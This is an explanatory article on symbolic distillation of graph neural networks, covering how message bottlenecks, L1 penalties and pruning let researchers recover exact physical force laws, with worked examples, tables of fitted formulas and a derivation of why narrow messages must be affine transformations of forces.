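# How bottlenecks, sparsity penalties and built-in structure let exact formulas be extracted from neural networks

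## What does it mean to take an exact formula out of a network?

Symbolic distillation is a method for replacing a trained neural network, or one part of it, with a short mathematical formula. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which are tuned during training until the outputs match a set of examples. The trained network often predicts well, but people can't read a law of nature from its tuned numbers. In symbolic distillation, researchers feed the network inputs, record its outputs and search for a formula that links the two. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, a review of the field, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) call this kind of interpretation functional because it concerns the map from input to output, whereas a mechanistic interpretation would trace the arithmetic inside the network.

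A formula extracted from a neural network is usually an approximation, but under some conditions it is exact, in the sense that it has the same form as the law behind the data. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) trained networks on the motion of simulated particles that attract, repel or pull on each other like springs, and in many cases recovered the force law used in the simulation. The law was easiest to recover from networks with constraints. Some had a bottleneck, which limited the information passing between two particles to two or three numbers. Others had a sparsity penalty, which penalized the size of those numbers during training. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) repeated the particle experiments and added another constraint, which gradually removes unneeded numbers during training.

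### Searching for a formula

Fitting a straight line means choosing the form y = ax + b in advance and adjusting a and b. Symbolic regression has to find the form too. The user supplies input variables and operators such as addition, division and logarithm, and a program looks for a combination of them, with fitted constants, that matches the data. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 such programs and found that none dominated on all the datasets. The task is also NP-hard, so in practice no known method can guarantee the best formula in reasonable time once the problem is large.

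A formula can be written as an expression tree, with an operator at each fork and a variable or constant at each tip. The tree for 0.36·m·Δx has five nodes: one constant, two variables and two multiplications. PySR, an open-source program by Cranmer, searches over such trees using a procedure modelled on natural selection. It keeps several populations of trees, draws a few trees at random, and usually picks the one that best balances accuracy and brevity. It then alters a copy by changing an operator, adding or deleting a node, or swapping a branch with another tree. Occasionally it simplifies a formula (x + x + x becomes 3x) or retunes the constants.

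Longer formulas can fit the data more closely, so the program returns the most accurate formula it found at each level of complexity. In the simplest version, complexity is the number of nodes in the formula. Cranmer and colleagues counted each exponential, logarithm and if-then condition as three nodes because these operations are more elaborate. Other programs measure complexity differently, so their scores can't be compared. The tests in *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) therefore use a common measure, the number of nodes in each formula after algebraic simplification.

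### The graph network

The network that Cranmer and colleagues distilled is a graph network, a design for data about objects and the connections between them. Take a handful of particles in a plane, any two of which attract each other with a force of strength m₁m₂/r, where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Each particle i has a list of features v_i, which holds its position, velocity, charge and mass. The network predicts the acceleration a_i of every particle in three stages:

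e_ij = φᵉ(v_i, v_j)

ē_i = Σ_j e_ij

a_i ≈ φᵛ(v_i, ē_i)

The edge model φᵉ takes a receiving particle i and a sending particle j and computes a vector called the message. The network sums all the messages that reach particle i. The node model φᵛ takes this sum and the receiver's own features and computes the predicted acceleration. Both models are small neural networks (in the 2020 work, each has two hidden layers of 300 units), and they are trained together. The training error measures only the difference between the predicted and simulated accelerations.

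Newtonian mechanics can be written in this form. If the edge model computed the force of j on i, the sum would be the net force on i, and the node model would only have to divide by the mass. But the training data don't include forces, and many other pairs of edge and node models would give the same accelerations, so the network doesn't have to learn this pair.

### Four steps, and a list to choose from

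In distillation, researchers first train the network, then record the inputs and outputs of one part, such as the edge model, over a sample of data. They run symbolic regression on that record and replace the part with the chosen formula.

Cranmer and colleagues recorded 5,000 examples for each test. Where a message had many components, they fitted the one that carried the most information, which for most of their networks meant the one that varied most. To help the search, they replaced the raw positions with the displacements Δx = x₂ − x₁ and Δy = y₂ − y₁ (particle 1 receives, particle 2 sends) and the distance r, so the search did not have to find the role of distance by itself. Once the formulas are back in the model, a second fit adjusts their constants to the original data, because the network's error and the formula's error would otherwise accumulate. The SymTorch software of Tan and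 colleagues handles the recording and replacement for any part of a network written in PyTorch, a standard programming library, and lets the remaining parts continue training with the formula in place.

Researchers have also used the same routine on problems other than particles. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) applies it to partial differential equations, with messages of one or two components. Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026), in *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, apply it to the properties of crystals, molecules and catalyst surfaces.

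For the attracting particles, Cranmer and colleagues trained a network with two-component messages and fitted formulas to one component. The best formulas from complexity 5 upwards were as follows, with the scores in the last column calculated from the printed errors.

| Complexity | Formula for the message component | Mean absolute error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.360 m₂Δx | 85.7 | – |
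| 6 | −8.71 Δx/r | 68.3 | 0.23 |
| 8 | −34.8 Δx/r² | 31.2 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6 m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6 m₂Δx)/r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7 Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx)/r² | 0.466 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 20 | (4.58 m₂Δy − Δx − 15.2 m₂Δx)/r² − 0.227 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 22 | (4.53 m₂Δy − 1.53 Δx − 15.0 m₂Δx)/r² − 0.209 | 0.378 | 0.00 |

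The score is the fall in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity:

score = −(ln error_new − ln error_previous) / (complexity_new − complexity_previous)

Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the highest score, as a numerical version of Occam's razor. Here that formula has complexity 16. Raising the complexity from 14 to 16 cuts the error by a factor of more than five, while raising it from 16 to 18 cuts the error by a tenth.

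The chosen formula has the right dependence on distance, since a force of strength 1/r along the direction (Δx, Δy)/r gives (Δx, Δy)/r². It contains the sender's mass m₂ but not the receiver's mass m₁. Tan and colleagues found the same omission in their own networks. They explain that the edge model can compute the acceleration that particle 2 causes in particle 1 instead of the force. That acceleration is the force divided by m₁, so the node model doesn't need to do the division.

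The rule can select a poor formula. On the list that Cranmer and colleagues print for an attraction of strength 1/r², −142 m₂Δy/r³ (complexity 12) scores 0.44, while (6.07 + 19.9 m₂Δx − 154 m₂Δy)/r³ (complexity 20) scores 0.42. The shorter formula wins even though it omits the horizontal displacement and its error is almost nine times as large. PySR's default setting avoids this by scoring only formulas whose error is within one and a half times the lowest on the list, so it selects the longer formula. That formula still includes a constant, 6.07, which the true law lacks.

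### Good prediction, good fit and the right form

Three claims about a distilled network are easily confused: that the network predicts well, that the formula fits the network, and that the formula has the form of the true law. Even together, the first two don't establish the third.

Accurate predictions of acceleration are not evidence that a network's messages are forces. On springs in two dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues compared a standard network, whose messages had 100 components and no constraint, with a bottleneck network, whose messages had two components. The two networks' errors on new data were almost the same, at 0.047 and 0.046. The researchers then tried to express the two most variable message components of each network as linear combinations of the true force components. The R² of the fit, which is the share of the variation it accounts for, was 1.000 for the bottleneck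 network and 0.032 for the standard network.

Numerical fit can also mislead. In the table above, the formula at complexity 14 has an error 97% lower than the one at complexity 5, which would be good enough for many applications. It is still physically wrong, because the sender's mass affects the horizontal term but not the vertical term. Symbolic regression benchmarks therefore measure fit and equation recovery separately. *ParFam* (2023), for example, reports a symbolic solution rate, the percentage of equations recovered, and an accuracy solution rate, the percentage of cases with R² above 0.999.

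A formula may also reproduce the network's errors. Tan and colleagues had a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and ran symbolic regression on its answers. The correct formula, x₀x₁, was among the candidates, but x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)), which is the product plus an oscillating correction, scored better. They take the extra term as a sign of systematic errors in the model. If so, the formula accurately describes what the network computes, even though it is wrong as a formula for multiplication. The scoring rule may also be partly responsible, because it uses the logarithm of the error, which can fall a lot after a trivial improvement if the error is already tiny.

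Checking whether a formula has the right form requires knowing the true law, which makes simulated particles a convenient test. Wetzel and colleagues similarly distinguish verifying a concept that researchers already have in mind from discovering a new one. Yao and colleagues study molecules binding to catalyst surfaces, where no short law is known, so choosing a formula means balancing accuracy against length. One of their distilled models has 1,912 coefficients and linear terms and a test error of 0.23 electronvolts, while another has 801 and an error of 0.27.

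### Exact up to a change of coordinates

Exact recovery means that the extracted formula has the same functional form as the true law, up to a linear transformation and an added constant. Small errors in the fitted constants are acceptable, such as a coefficient of 1.37 instead of 1.36, but a missing mass or a wrong power of r is a failure unless the permitted transformation accounts for it.

We have to allow for a linear transformation because of how the network is designed. Suppose a network's messages equal the forces. Multiplying every message by an invertible matrix A rotates, stretches or mixes its components in a way that A⁻¹ can undo. The new messages add up to A times the original sum, so a node model that first applies A⁻¹ will predict the same accelerations. Both versions have the same prediction error, so no amount of acceleration data can distinguish them. The first message component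 therefore need not line up with the simulation's x axis.

The node model can also undo a constant added to the messages. If every particle receives n messages and each has the same vector b added to it, the node model can subtract nb from the sum. The matrix may also differ between receivers, because the node model has access to the receiver's features. Dividing the force by m₁ is one such transformation, so the missing m₁ in the attracting-particle formula is not an error. The claim that a message of the right size should differ from the force by at most a linear transformation is stronger and needs a proof.

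### A worked example with a spring

Two particles joined by a spring of rest length 1 have the potential energy (r − 1)². The force on the receiving particle is minus the gradient of this energy with respect to its position:

(F_x, F_y) = 2(Δx, Δy)(1 − 1/r)

The simulation adds 0.01 to each distance to avoid division by zero, which makes little difference here. When the particles are more than one unit apart, the last bracket is positive and the force pulls particle 1 towards particle 2, but when they are closer, the force pushes them apart.

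Cranmer and colleagues trained a network on such springs in two dimensions with an L1 penalty, a training cost proportional to the summed absolute values of the message components. For the most variable component, here e₁, they extracted

e₁ = 1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

This does not look much like a spring. But the coefficients in front of the displacements nearly repeat in the numerator of the fraction, so the formula factors:

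e₁ ≈ (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r) − 0.0025

The only leftover is −0.01Δy/r, which is under one per cent of the vertical term's coefficient. Substituting the force components gives

e₁ ≈ 0.30F_x + 0.68F_y − 0.0025

The message component is thus a fixed weighted sum of the two force components, plus a negligible constant. Ignoring the constant, it is the force along a direction about 66 degrees from the x axis, multiplied by 0.74.

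The form that Cranmer and colleagues print as the expected answer is (a·(Δx, Δy))(r − 1) + b, with fitted constants a and b. It omits a division by r. The force has size proportional to r − 1 and points along the unit vector (Δx, Δy)/r, so the correct factor is (r − 1)/r, or 1 − 1/r. At a distance of 2 the printed form is already twice too large. The extracted formula agrees with the simulation and contradicts the printed expectation, which looks like a slip in writing up. Tan and colleagues later obtained a spring message with the division in place, from a bottleneck network of their own:

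(1/r − 0.9995)(0.886Δy + 1.856Δx) + 0.032

They define the displacements the other way round, as x₁ − x₂ and y₁ − y₂, which reverses the sign of the first bracket.

One message component is a single equation in two unknowns, F_x and F_y, so recovering the whole force takes a second. Tan and colleagues' formula cannot serve, because it comes from a different network with its own mixture. Suppose, purely as an invented illustration, that the second component of the 2020 network had been

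e₂ = (1.40Δx − 0.60Δy)(1 − 1/r) + 0.01 = 0.70F_x − 0.30F_y + 0.01

Together the two components form a pair of linear equations, with the mixing matrix

A = [0.30, 0.68; 0.70, −0.30]

Its determinant is 0.30 × (−0.30) − 0.68 × 0.70 = −0.566. Since this is not zero, the matrix has an inverse, and the force comes out as

F_x ≈ 0.53(e₁ + 0.0025) + 1.20(e₂ − 0.01)

F_y ≈ 1.24(e₁ + 0.0025) − 0.53(e₂ − 0.01)

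We can check this with a sender at Δx = 3, Δy = 4, so that r = 5. The true force is 2 × (3, 4) × 0.8 = (4.8, 6.4). The extracted formula gives e₁ = 5.78 and the invented one gives e₂ = 1.45. Substituting these values into the two equations gives (4.79, 6.41), which differs slightly from the true force because of the leftover term and rounding.

Knowing the true force made it possible to write down A. Someone who didn't know it would still see that both components are linear in the displacements and share the factor 1 − 1/r, which is enough to fix the form of the law. The node model has to undo the mixing anyway, because it outputs an acceleration along the ordinary x and y axes.

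A failed extraction shows the limits of allowing linear transformations. A network was trained on springs in three dimensions with a KL penalty, which pulls each component of its noisy messages towards a standard bell curve. The extracted formula was 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz. This is also a mixture of displacements, and it is nearly proportional to a mixture of the true force components when the particles are far apart and 1/r is small. But it lacks the factor 1 − 1/r, so it describes a spring with no rest length, which pulls at every distance. No linear transformation of the messages can restore that factor.

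## Why must a message of the right size be a linear transformation of the force?

The node model receives only the sum of the messages, which limits how they can encode the forces. Suppose forces had a single component and the edge model computed the cube of each force. For a particle with one neighbour, the node model could recover the force by taking the cube root. But two neighbours that each exert a force of 1 produce messages that add up to 2, and so do two neighbours that exert forces of 0 and 1.26. The net force is 2 in the first case and 1.26 in the second, but the node model receives the same input in both, so it cannot give both answers.

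Cranmer and colleagues generalised this observation, arguing that messages with as many components as the force must be linear transformations of it. They present the argument as a rough sketch, and it has gaps. The conclusion still holds once those gaps are filled, but only if, as allowed earlier, the message can include an added constant and the transformation can differ between receivers.

### The argument of 2020

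In Newtonian mechanics the net force on a particle is the sum of the forces from its neighbours. Cranmer and colleagues assume that the trained network predicts accelerations perfectly for any number of particles. They also ignore mass, so acceleration and force become the same quantity. If f_ij is the force of particle j on particle i, perfect prediction means

(1) φᵛ(v_i, Σ_j e_ij) = Σ_j f_ij

Since this holds for any number of neighbours, it holds for one:

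(2) φᵛ(v_i, e_ij) = f_ij

Substituting (2) for each force on the right of (1) gives

(3) φᵛ(v_i, Σ_j e_ij) = Σ_j φᵛ(v_i, e_ij)

So the node model gives the same result whether it is applied to the sum or to each message separately, with the results added afterwards. Tan and colleagues, who repeat the derivation, write this out for two messages:

(4) φᵛ(v_i, e_a + e_b) = φᵛ(v_i, e_a) + φᵛ(v_i, e_b)

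Mathematicians call a function with this property additive. Cranmer and colleagues conclude that, for a given receiver, the node model is a linear transformation of the summed message. They add that this transformation has an inverse when the message and the force have the same number of components. Equation (2) then becomes

(5) e_ij = φᵛ(v_i, ·)⁻¹(f_ij)

The inverse of a linear transformation is also linear, so the message is a linear transformation of the force.

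### From additive to linear

An additive function is not always linear, and a linear transformation between spaces of equal dimension does not always have an inverse. The sketch does not address either point, but both gaps can be filled with standard mathematics.

Equation (4) is Cauchy's functional equation. Additivity implies that doubling the input doubles the output and that a third of the input gives a third of the output. The same holds for every rational multiple (Gselmann, 2019, *Characterizations of derivations*). Irrational multiples need another assumption. If the function is continuous, its value at an irrational multiple must be the limit of its values at nearby rational multiples, which makes the function linear. Without continuity, there are other, extremely irregular solutions, which Hamel constructed in 1905. *Remarks on the Cauchy functional equation and variations of it*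 (Reem, 2010) lists many weaker conditions that also exclude these solutions, such as being bounded on an interval.

The particle networks meet this condition because their layers alternate between linear maps and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Both are continuous, so the whole network is too.

Cauchy's equation covers all pairs of vectors, but training constrains the node model only on messages that occur. Reem warns that nonlinear solutions can appear on a restricted domain, even under strong regularity conditions. For example, suppose that every message had the form (t, t²) with t positive, and that no particle had more than two neighbours. The sum of two messages would be (s + t, s² + t²), from which the node model could compute s and t, apply any continuous function to each, and add the results. The predictions could be perfect even though the messages were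 not linearly related to the forces.

This example works because the messages lie on a curve, which can't happen in the particle simulations if the message has the right size. If the receiver stays fixed and one sender moves within a small enough patch of the plane, different positions give different forces, except at special distances such as the rest length of a spring. Different forces need different messages, because otherwise some predictions would be wrong. By Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem, a continuous one-to-one map from an open patch of the plane into the plane covers an open patch. Two-component messages therefore fill an area, and the same reasoning applies in three dimensions.

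A square matrix has an inverse exactly when its outputs span the whole space. Equal dimension alone is not enough, since the matrix that sends every vector to zero is square but has no inverse. Perfect prediction ensures an inverse here, because the node model must be able to output every force that occurs, and these forces span the whole space. If all the particles in a three-dimensional simulation stayed in one plane, the forces would span only two dimensions and this argument would fail. The third message component could then carry something unrelated to the force, as can also happen when messages have more components than the force.

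### A fixed number of neighbours

The premise that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles does not match the training data. Tan and colleagues used systems of four particles. Cranmer and colleagues simulated systems of four and eight, but trained each network they describe on systems of one size. In a four-particle system, every particle receives three messages. Training never includes a particle with a single neighbour, so the data don't support equation (2).

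For a receiver with three neighbours, perfect prediction only gives

φᵛ(v_i, e₁ + e₂ + e₃) = f₁ + f₂ + f₃

This still determines a great deal. If the receiver and two of the senders stay fixed, the only thing that can change the prediction is the remaining message. Two senders with the same message must therefore exert the same force, so the force is some function g of the message. The equation becomes

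φᵛ(v_i, e₁ + e₂ + e₃) = g(e₁) + g(e₂) + g(e₃)

This is a three-term version of Pexider's equation, which resembles Cauchy's but allows different functions on the two sides. Reem extends his analysis to Pexider's equation, whose regular solutions share one linear map but can have different added constants.

A short argument shows why. Replace e₁ and e₂ with two copies of their midpoint. The sum of the messages doesn't change, so the net force can't change either:

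g(e₁) + g(e₂) = 2g((e₁ + e₂)/2)

The force at the midpoint of two messages is thus the average of the two forces. Mathematicians call this Jensen's equation. Gselmann gives the theorem that its solutions are additive functions plus a constant, and the theorem requires only a convex region with an interior, such as a disc. It therefore applies to messages that fill a limited area. Since the network is continuous, the additive part is linear, and solving for the message gives

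e_ij = A f_ij + b

where A is an invertible matrix and b is a constant vector. Such a function, a linear transformation plus a constant, is called affine. The node model can cancel the constant because it always receives the same number of messages.

The argument requires a particle to have at least two neighbours. In a system of two particles, each receives only one message, so there is no sum, and the cube from the opening example would also work.

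The offset b explains the constants that appear at the end of many extracted formulas. One of the clearest examples comes from a simulation by Cranmer and colleagues in which particles exert no force on each other at distances below 2. From a network with an L1 penalty they extracted

IF(r > 2, 0.15rΔy + 0.19rΔx, 0) − 0.038

At short distances this message is −0.038, although the force is zero. The messages from three close neighbours would add up to −0.114, which the node model has to map to zero force. Tan and colleagues list about ten candidate formulas for an attraction of strength 1/r², and all of them contain the constant 0.08. The constant was 0.086 for a network trained on charged particles.

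Training on systems of different sizes should remove the offset b. The node model does not receive the number of neighbours as an input, so it can't switch between subtracting 3b and 7b. If the same summed message can arise with three neighbours and with seven, the model can predict perfectly only if b is zero. For the same reason, a network trained on four particles and then applied to eight would subtract 3b instead of 7b and predict a spurious force of 4A⁻¹b.

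The theorem permits only a constant that stands alone. For the 1/r² attraction, Tan and colleagues also extracted this formula from a network with an L1 penalty:

m₂(Δx + Δy + 0.435)/r³

Here the constant is inside the bracket, so it adds a term 0.435m₂/r³ that changes with the sender's mass and distance. No choice of A and b can produce that term. The term is also fairly large, since the starting positions have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and the displacements therefore have one of about 1.4. Tan and colleagues count the formula as a successful reconstruction, but it does not meet the standard of exact recovery.

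### Force, acceleration or something else

Every step of the argument holds the receiver's features v_i fixed. The matrix and the offset can therefore be different for each receiver:

e_ij = A(v_i) f_ij + b(v_i)

Ignoring mass matters here because mass varies across receivers, and the network can divide by it in either the edge model or the node model. For any one receiver the mass is constant, so dividing by it doesn't affect linearity.

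This is why the messages for the two attractions could lack m₁. Those networks learned accelerations instead of forces. The edge model could also compute m₁ times the force, and the node model would then divide by m₁². In general, the edge model can multiply the force by any function of the receiver's features that is never zero.

Different force laws led to different versions of the message. The table compares the strength of each force with the strength of the messages that Cranmer and colleagues or Tan and colleagues extracted, leaving out constant factors and offsets. In all four simulations, the acceleration is the force divided by m₁.

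| Law | Strength of the force | Strength of the extracted message | The message corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r attraction | m₁m₂/r | m₂/r | acceleration |
| 1/r² attraction | m₁m₂/r² | m₂/r² | acceleration |
| Spring | r − 1 | r − 1 | force |
| Charged particles | q₁q₂/r² | q₁q₂/r² | force |

None of these messages contains m₁. But the forces between springs and between charges don't depend on mass, so in those cases a message without m₁ is a force, and the node model has to divide by m₁. This may be because training favours whichever version needs fewer inputs to the edge model. However, the charge formula doesn't quite fit this explanation. The formula printed by Tan and colleagues includes the receiver's charge q₁, even though the edge model could have left it out and the node model could have restored it.

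The missing mass also complicates the evidence that messages match forces. For the 1/r attraction in two dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues report that linear combinations of the true force components account for all the variation in the bottleneck network's messages (R² = 1.000). But the formula they extracted from a bottleneck network for the same law has no m₁. In their simulations, the logarithm of mass is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If m₁ is independent of the other variables, the R² between m₂Δx/r² and m₁m₂Δx/r² is the squared mean of m₁ divided by the mean of its square, which is 1/e, or about 0.37. Both results can be right if the "true force" in the comparison had already been divided by the receiver's mass, or if the results came from different networks, only one of which had learned to include m₁ in its messages.

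The derivation shows that messages are forces only up to a receiver-dependent factor. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, a 2026 review, instead treats being a force as a property of the messages, explaining the readable laws by the "inherent interpretability of vector messages as forces". To find out whether a message is a force, researchers also have to examine the node model, unless a physical law built into the network fixes the factor. The data determine the combined effect of the message and node models, which is the acceleration that each neighbour causes.

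### When prediction is only nearly perfect

No trained network predicts perfectly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its edge model can only approximate a curve such as 1/r. This leaves open whether a network with small prediction errors can still produce messages that are far from a linear transformation of the force.

Hyers answered a version of this question in 1941. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability*, he proved that if a function φ is almost additive, meaning that φ(x + y) differs from φ(x) + φ(y) by at most ε for all x and y, then exactly one additive function stays within ε of φ everywhere.

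The proof works by repeated doubling. Setting y = x shows that φ(2x) is within ε of 2φ(x), so φ(2x)/2 is within ε/2 of φ(x). The same reasoning applied to 2x shows that φ(4x)/4 is within ε/4 of φ(2x)/2. Each further doubling halves the possible change, and the changes add up to at most

ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε

The sequence therefore converges to a limit within ε of φ(x). This limit is additive, because the error in additivity is at most ε before the division by 2, 4, 8 and so on, which shrinks it to zero. If φ is continuous, the limit is also linear, because it stays within ε of φ and is therefore bounded on every bounded region.

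Suppose the node model predicts every force to within δ, whether the receiver has one neighbour or two. Equation (4) involves three predictions, so it holds to within 3δ. By the theorem, some linear map is then within 3δ of the node model, so it takes each message to within 4δ of the true force. For a fixed number of neighbours, the midpoint argument shows directly that the force at the midpoint of two messages is within δ of the average of the two forces.

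A small error in the force can still correspond to a large error in the message. If the linear map shrinks some direction of message space by a factor of ten, an error of 4δ in the force allows an error of up to 40δ in the message along that direction. The bound on the message error is therefore much looser for a nearly singular matrix than for one that scales all directions equally.

The theorem also requires a bound on the largest error, whereas researchers usually report the average. For the bottleneck network on the 1/r attraction, Tan and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 0.25 against a variance of 87.69, so the error is just under 3 per cent of the standard deviation. For the 1/r² attraction, the error is 25.25 against a variance of 98,642, or about 8 per cent of the standard deviation. These averages don't exclude much larger errors in rare situations, such as very close encounters,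 where the forces are largest and change fastest. The linear relationship could hold for most pairs of particles but fail in those situations.

The doubling argument also needs messages of unlimited size, whereas those in the training data cover a bounded range. Mathematicians have extended Hyers's theorem to smaller domains, but each extension has its own conditions. *Local stability of the additive functional equation and its applications* (Jung and Kim, 2003) proves it for a large class of unbounded domains, and uses the result to prove a corresponding theorem for Jensen's equation on restricted domains. For a trained network, Hyers's theorem is best understood as a reason to expect near-linearity within the range of the data. It does not establish how the node model behaves on sums far larger than any in training.

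Some of the other assumptions hold exactly. The network adds the messages by design, it is continuous, and a bottleneck fixes the number of components at the chosen value. With an L1 or KL penalty, the number of components is only approximately right, because the penalty can leave small amounts of information in unneeded components.

Symbolic regression can still find a formula with exactly the right form when the message is only nearly linear in the force, because it favours short formulas. A slight bend in the relationship usually has no short description, so the extra terms needed to fit it would add too much complexity for the accuracy gained. The search can then return the true law with slightly wrong constants. Errors that follow a simple pattern can still end up in the formula, as may have happened in the multiplication example.

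## What goes wrong when messages are too wide, and how do penalties and pruning correct it?

A message with as many components as the force must be a linear transformation of it, apart from an added constant. In the standard network, messages have 100 components, while the force has two or three. This network predicts two-dimensional springs as well as the bottleneck network does, but the message components that vary most have almost no linear relationship with the force. This is possible because the extra width lets messages contain terms that the node model cancels, and the node model no longer has to be linear.

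### Material that the node model cancels

Suppose the force has one component and the message has two, which the node model adds. A force of 2 could produce the message (1, 1) or (5, −3), since both add up to 2. The difference between these messages is (4, −4), which adds up to zero and has no effect on the prediction. Another pair of particles with the same force might produce (−7, 9), which is (1, 1) plus (−8, 8). If one particle receives both (5, −3) and (−7, 9), the messages sum to (−2, 6), and the node model correctly predicts a net force of 4.

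The same can happen with 100 components. Suppose that, for a given receiver, the node model multiplies the summed message by a matrix B with two rows and 100 columns. It predicts every force correctly if B e_ij = f_ij. The messages that satisfy this equation are

e_ij = A f_ij + n_ij, with B n_ij = 0

Here A is a fixed matrix for which BA is the identity, so A f_ij is one message that gives the right force. The null-space component n_ij lies in the null space of B, the 98-dimensional space of vectors that B maps to zero. It can depend in any way on the positions, velocities, charges and masses of the two particles.

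The message still contains the force, since multiplying by B recovers it. But symbolic regression fits one component at a time, and each component is now a mixture of the force and an arbitrary function. In the two-component example, the components are f/2 + n and f/2 − n, which add up to f. If n is independent of the force and has four times the standard deviation of f/2, the force accounts for 1/17 of the variance in each component, or about 6 per cent.

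Training on accelerations doesn't remove the null-space component n, because the prediction error depends on a message only through B e_ij and is therefore the same for any n. The value of n depends on the random starting weights and on side effects of other changes during training. Picking the most variable message components doesn't help either, because a large n makes a message component more variable.

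Cranmer and colleagues give an example of a failed extraction from a standard network, trained on the 1/r attraction in three dimensions:

(0.041 + m₂·IF(Δz > 0, 0.021, 0.067))/r

The IF term equals 0.021 when Δz is positive and 0.067 otherwise. The formula contains m₂/r, the strength of the acceleration, so part of the law is visible. But a force component should change sign when the sender moves to the opposite side of the receiver, and this formula is always positive.

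A message can contain the force even when each of its components has only a weak linear relationship with it. Cranmer and colleagues report R² values for individual components, which are low whenever the null-space part of the message is large. The reverse test, predicting the force from all 100 components, would succeed regardless of the null-space part, provided the node model was linear.

### Room for more than the force

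The node model may not be linear, however. The argument for linearity with narrow messages assumed that the messages fill an area or a volume, and messages with 100 components can't fill a 100-dimensional space. In two dimensions each particle has six features: two for position, two for velocity, a charge and a mass. If the receiver stays fixed, the message depends only on the sender's six features, so the messages lie on a surface with at most six dimensions. The node model can then be nonlinear and still predict perfectly, as in the earlier example with messages of the form (t, t²).

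In principle, the edge model doesn't have to compute forces. Three senders have 18 features between them, and a sum of 100 numbers has room to encode them all, so the node model could decode the features and calculate the forces itself. Tan and colleagues write that, more generally, a network without suitable constraints may split a single function across several components, which makes it hard to isolate any component with a physical meaning.

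A bottleneck prevents both problems by fixing the width in advance. The alternative is to start with a wide message and narrow it during training, for example with an L1 penalty. Cranmer and colleagues found that, with limited training time, networks with this penalty predicted better than bottleneck networks in most cases. They speculate that this may be connected to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network is more likely to contain a small subnetwork whose random starting weights happen to train well.

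### The L1 penalty

With an L1 penalty, training minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_v + 0.01 L_e + 10⁻⁸ L_n

L_v = (1/N_v) Σ_i |a_i − â_i|

L_e = (1/N_e) Σ_k |e_k|

L_n = Σ_l w_l²

The first term, L_v, is the prediction error averaged over the N_v particles, where a_i is the true acceleration and â_i the predicted one. The message penalty, L_e, is the average over the N_e messages. The bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. L_n is the sum of all the network's squared weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The standard and bottleneck networks use the same loss without L_e.

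The message (5, −3) has an L1 norm of 5 + 3 = 8. Removing the cancelling part (4, −4) leaves (1, 1), whose norm is 2. The prediction doesn't change, so the total loss falls by 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 for such a message. That is more than the L1 network's entire prediction error on two-dimensional springs, which was 0.045.

The absolute value matters because its slope doesn't depend on the component's size. Reducing a component from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the penalty as much as reducing it from 5.02 to 5.01, so the L1 penalty keeps shrinking unneeded components until they are nearly zero. With a squared penalty, the reduction would get smaller as the component shrank, and many small nonzero components would remain.

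Tan and colleagues use the same weight of 0.01, but they define N_e as the total number of parameters in the messages. Taken literally, this definition averages the penalty over the 100 components as well as over the messages, which would make it 100 times weaker than in the 2020 version. The difference may only be in notation.

### Splitting and shrinking

The L1 penalty doesn't remove every null-space component. If the node model adds two message components, a force of 2 can be sent as (2, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 1.5) or any other (a, 2 − a) with a between 0 and 2, and the penalty is always 2. If the force is always split in the same proportion, each component is a constant multiple of the force and the formula can still be recovered. But if the proportion varies from one pair of particles to the next, for example with the senders' velocities, the components follow no simple formula, even though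 the penalty is as low as it can be for this node model.

This tie exists only if the node model gives the two components equal weight. If it multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0.8, sending a force of 2 incurs a penalty of 2 through the first component and 2.5 through the second, so the penalty is lowest when only the first is used. Small differences in weight also tend to grow, because the training signal for a weight is proportional to the component it multiplies. The tie is therefore unlikely to last through training, although the penalty doesn't rule it out.

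A network can also reduce the penalty without removing anything from the messages. If the edge model divides every message by 100 and the node model multiplies the sum by 100, the predictions stay the same and L_e falls by a factor of 100. The null-space component shrinks along with the force, so the messages are no easier to read. Only the penalty on the network's weights discourages this, and it is very small.

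A simplified case shows how small. Suppose that the force has an average size of 1, that the edge model divides it by b, and that the node model restores it with a single weight b. The two penalties add up to

0.01/b + 10⁻⁸b²

which is lowest when b is about 79. The messages could thus become about 79 times smaller than the forces before the weight penalty stopped them from shrinking further.

The L1 networks didn't shrink their messages nearly this much. The spring message in the worked example was the force along one direction multiplied by 0.74. Training may have ended before the messages could shrink further, or the many weights in a real node model may make rescaling less favorable than in the simplified case. Either way, nothing in the loss sets a natural scale for the messages, so the coefficients of an extracted formula are a poor guide to the strength of the force.

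### Why the axes can point anywhere

With two-component forces, the L1 penalty also depends on direction. Suppose the two message components measure the force along two perpendicular axes. A force of size 1 at an angle θ to the first axis then has a penalty of |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is 1 if the force lies along an axis and 1.41 if it lies halfway between them. If all the forces in a simulation lay along one line, training could reduce the penalty by rotating the axes so that one lay along it.

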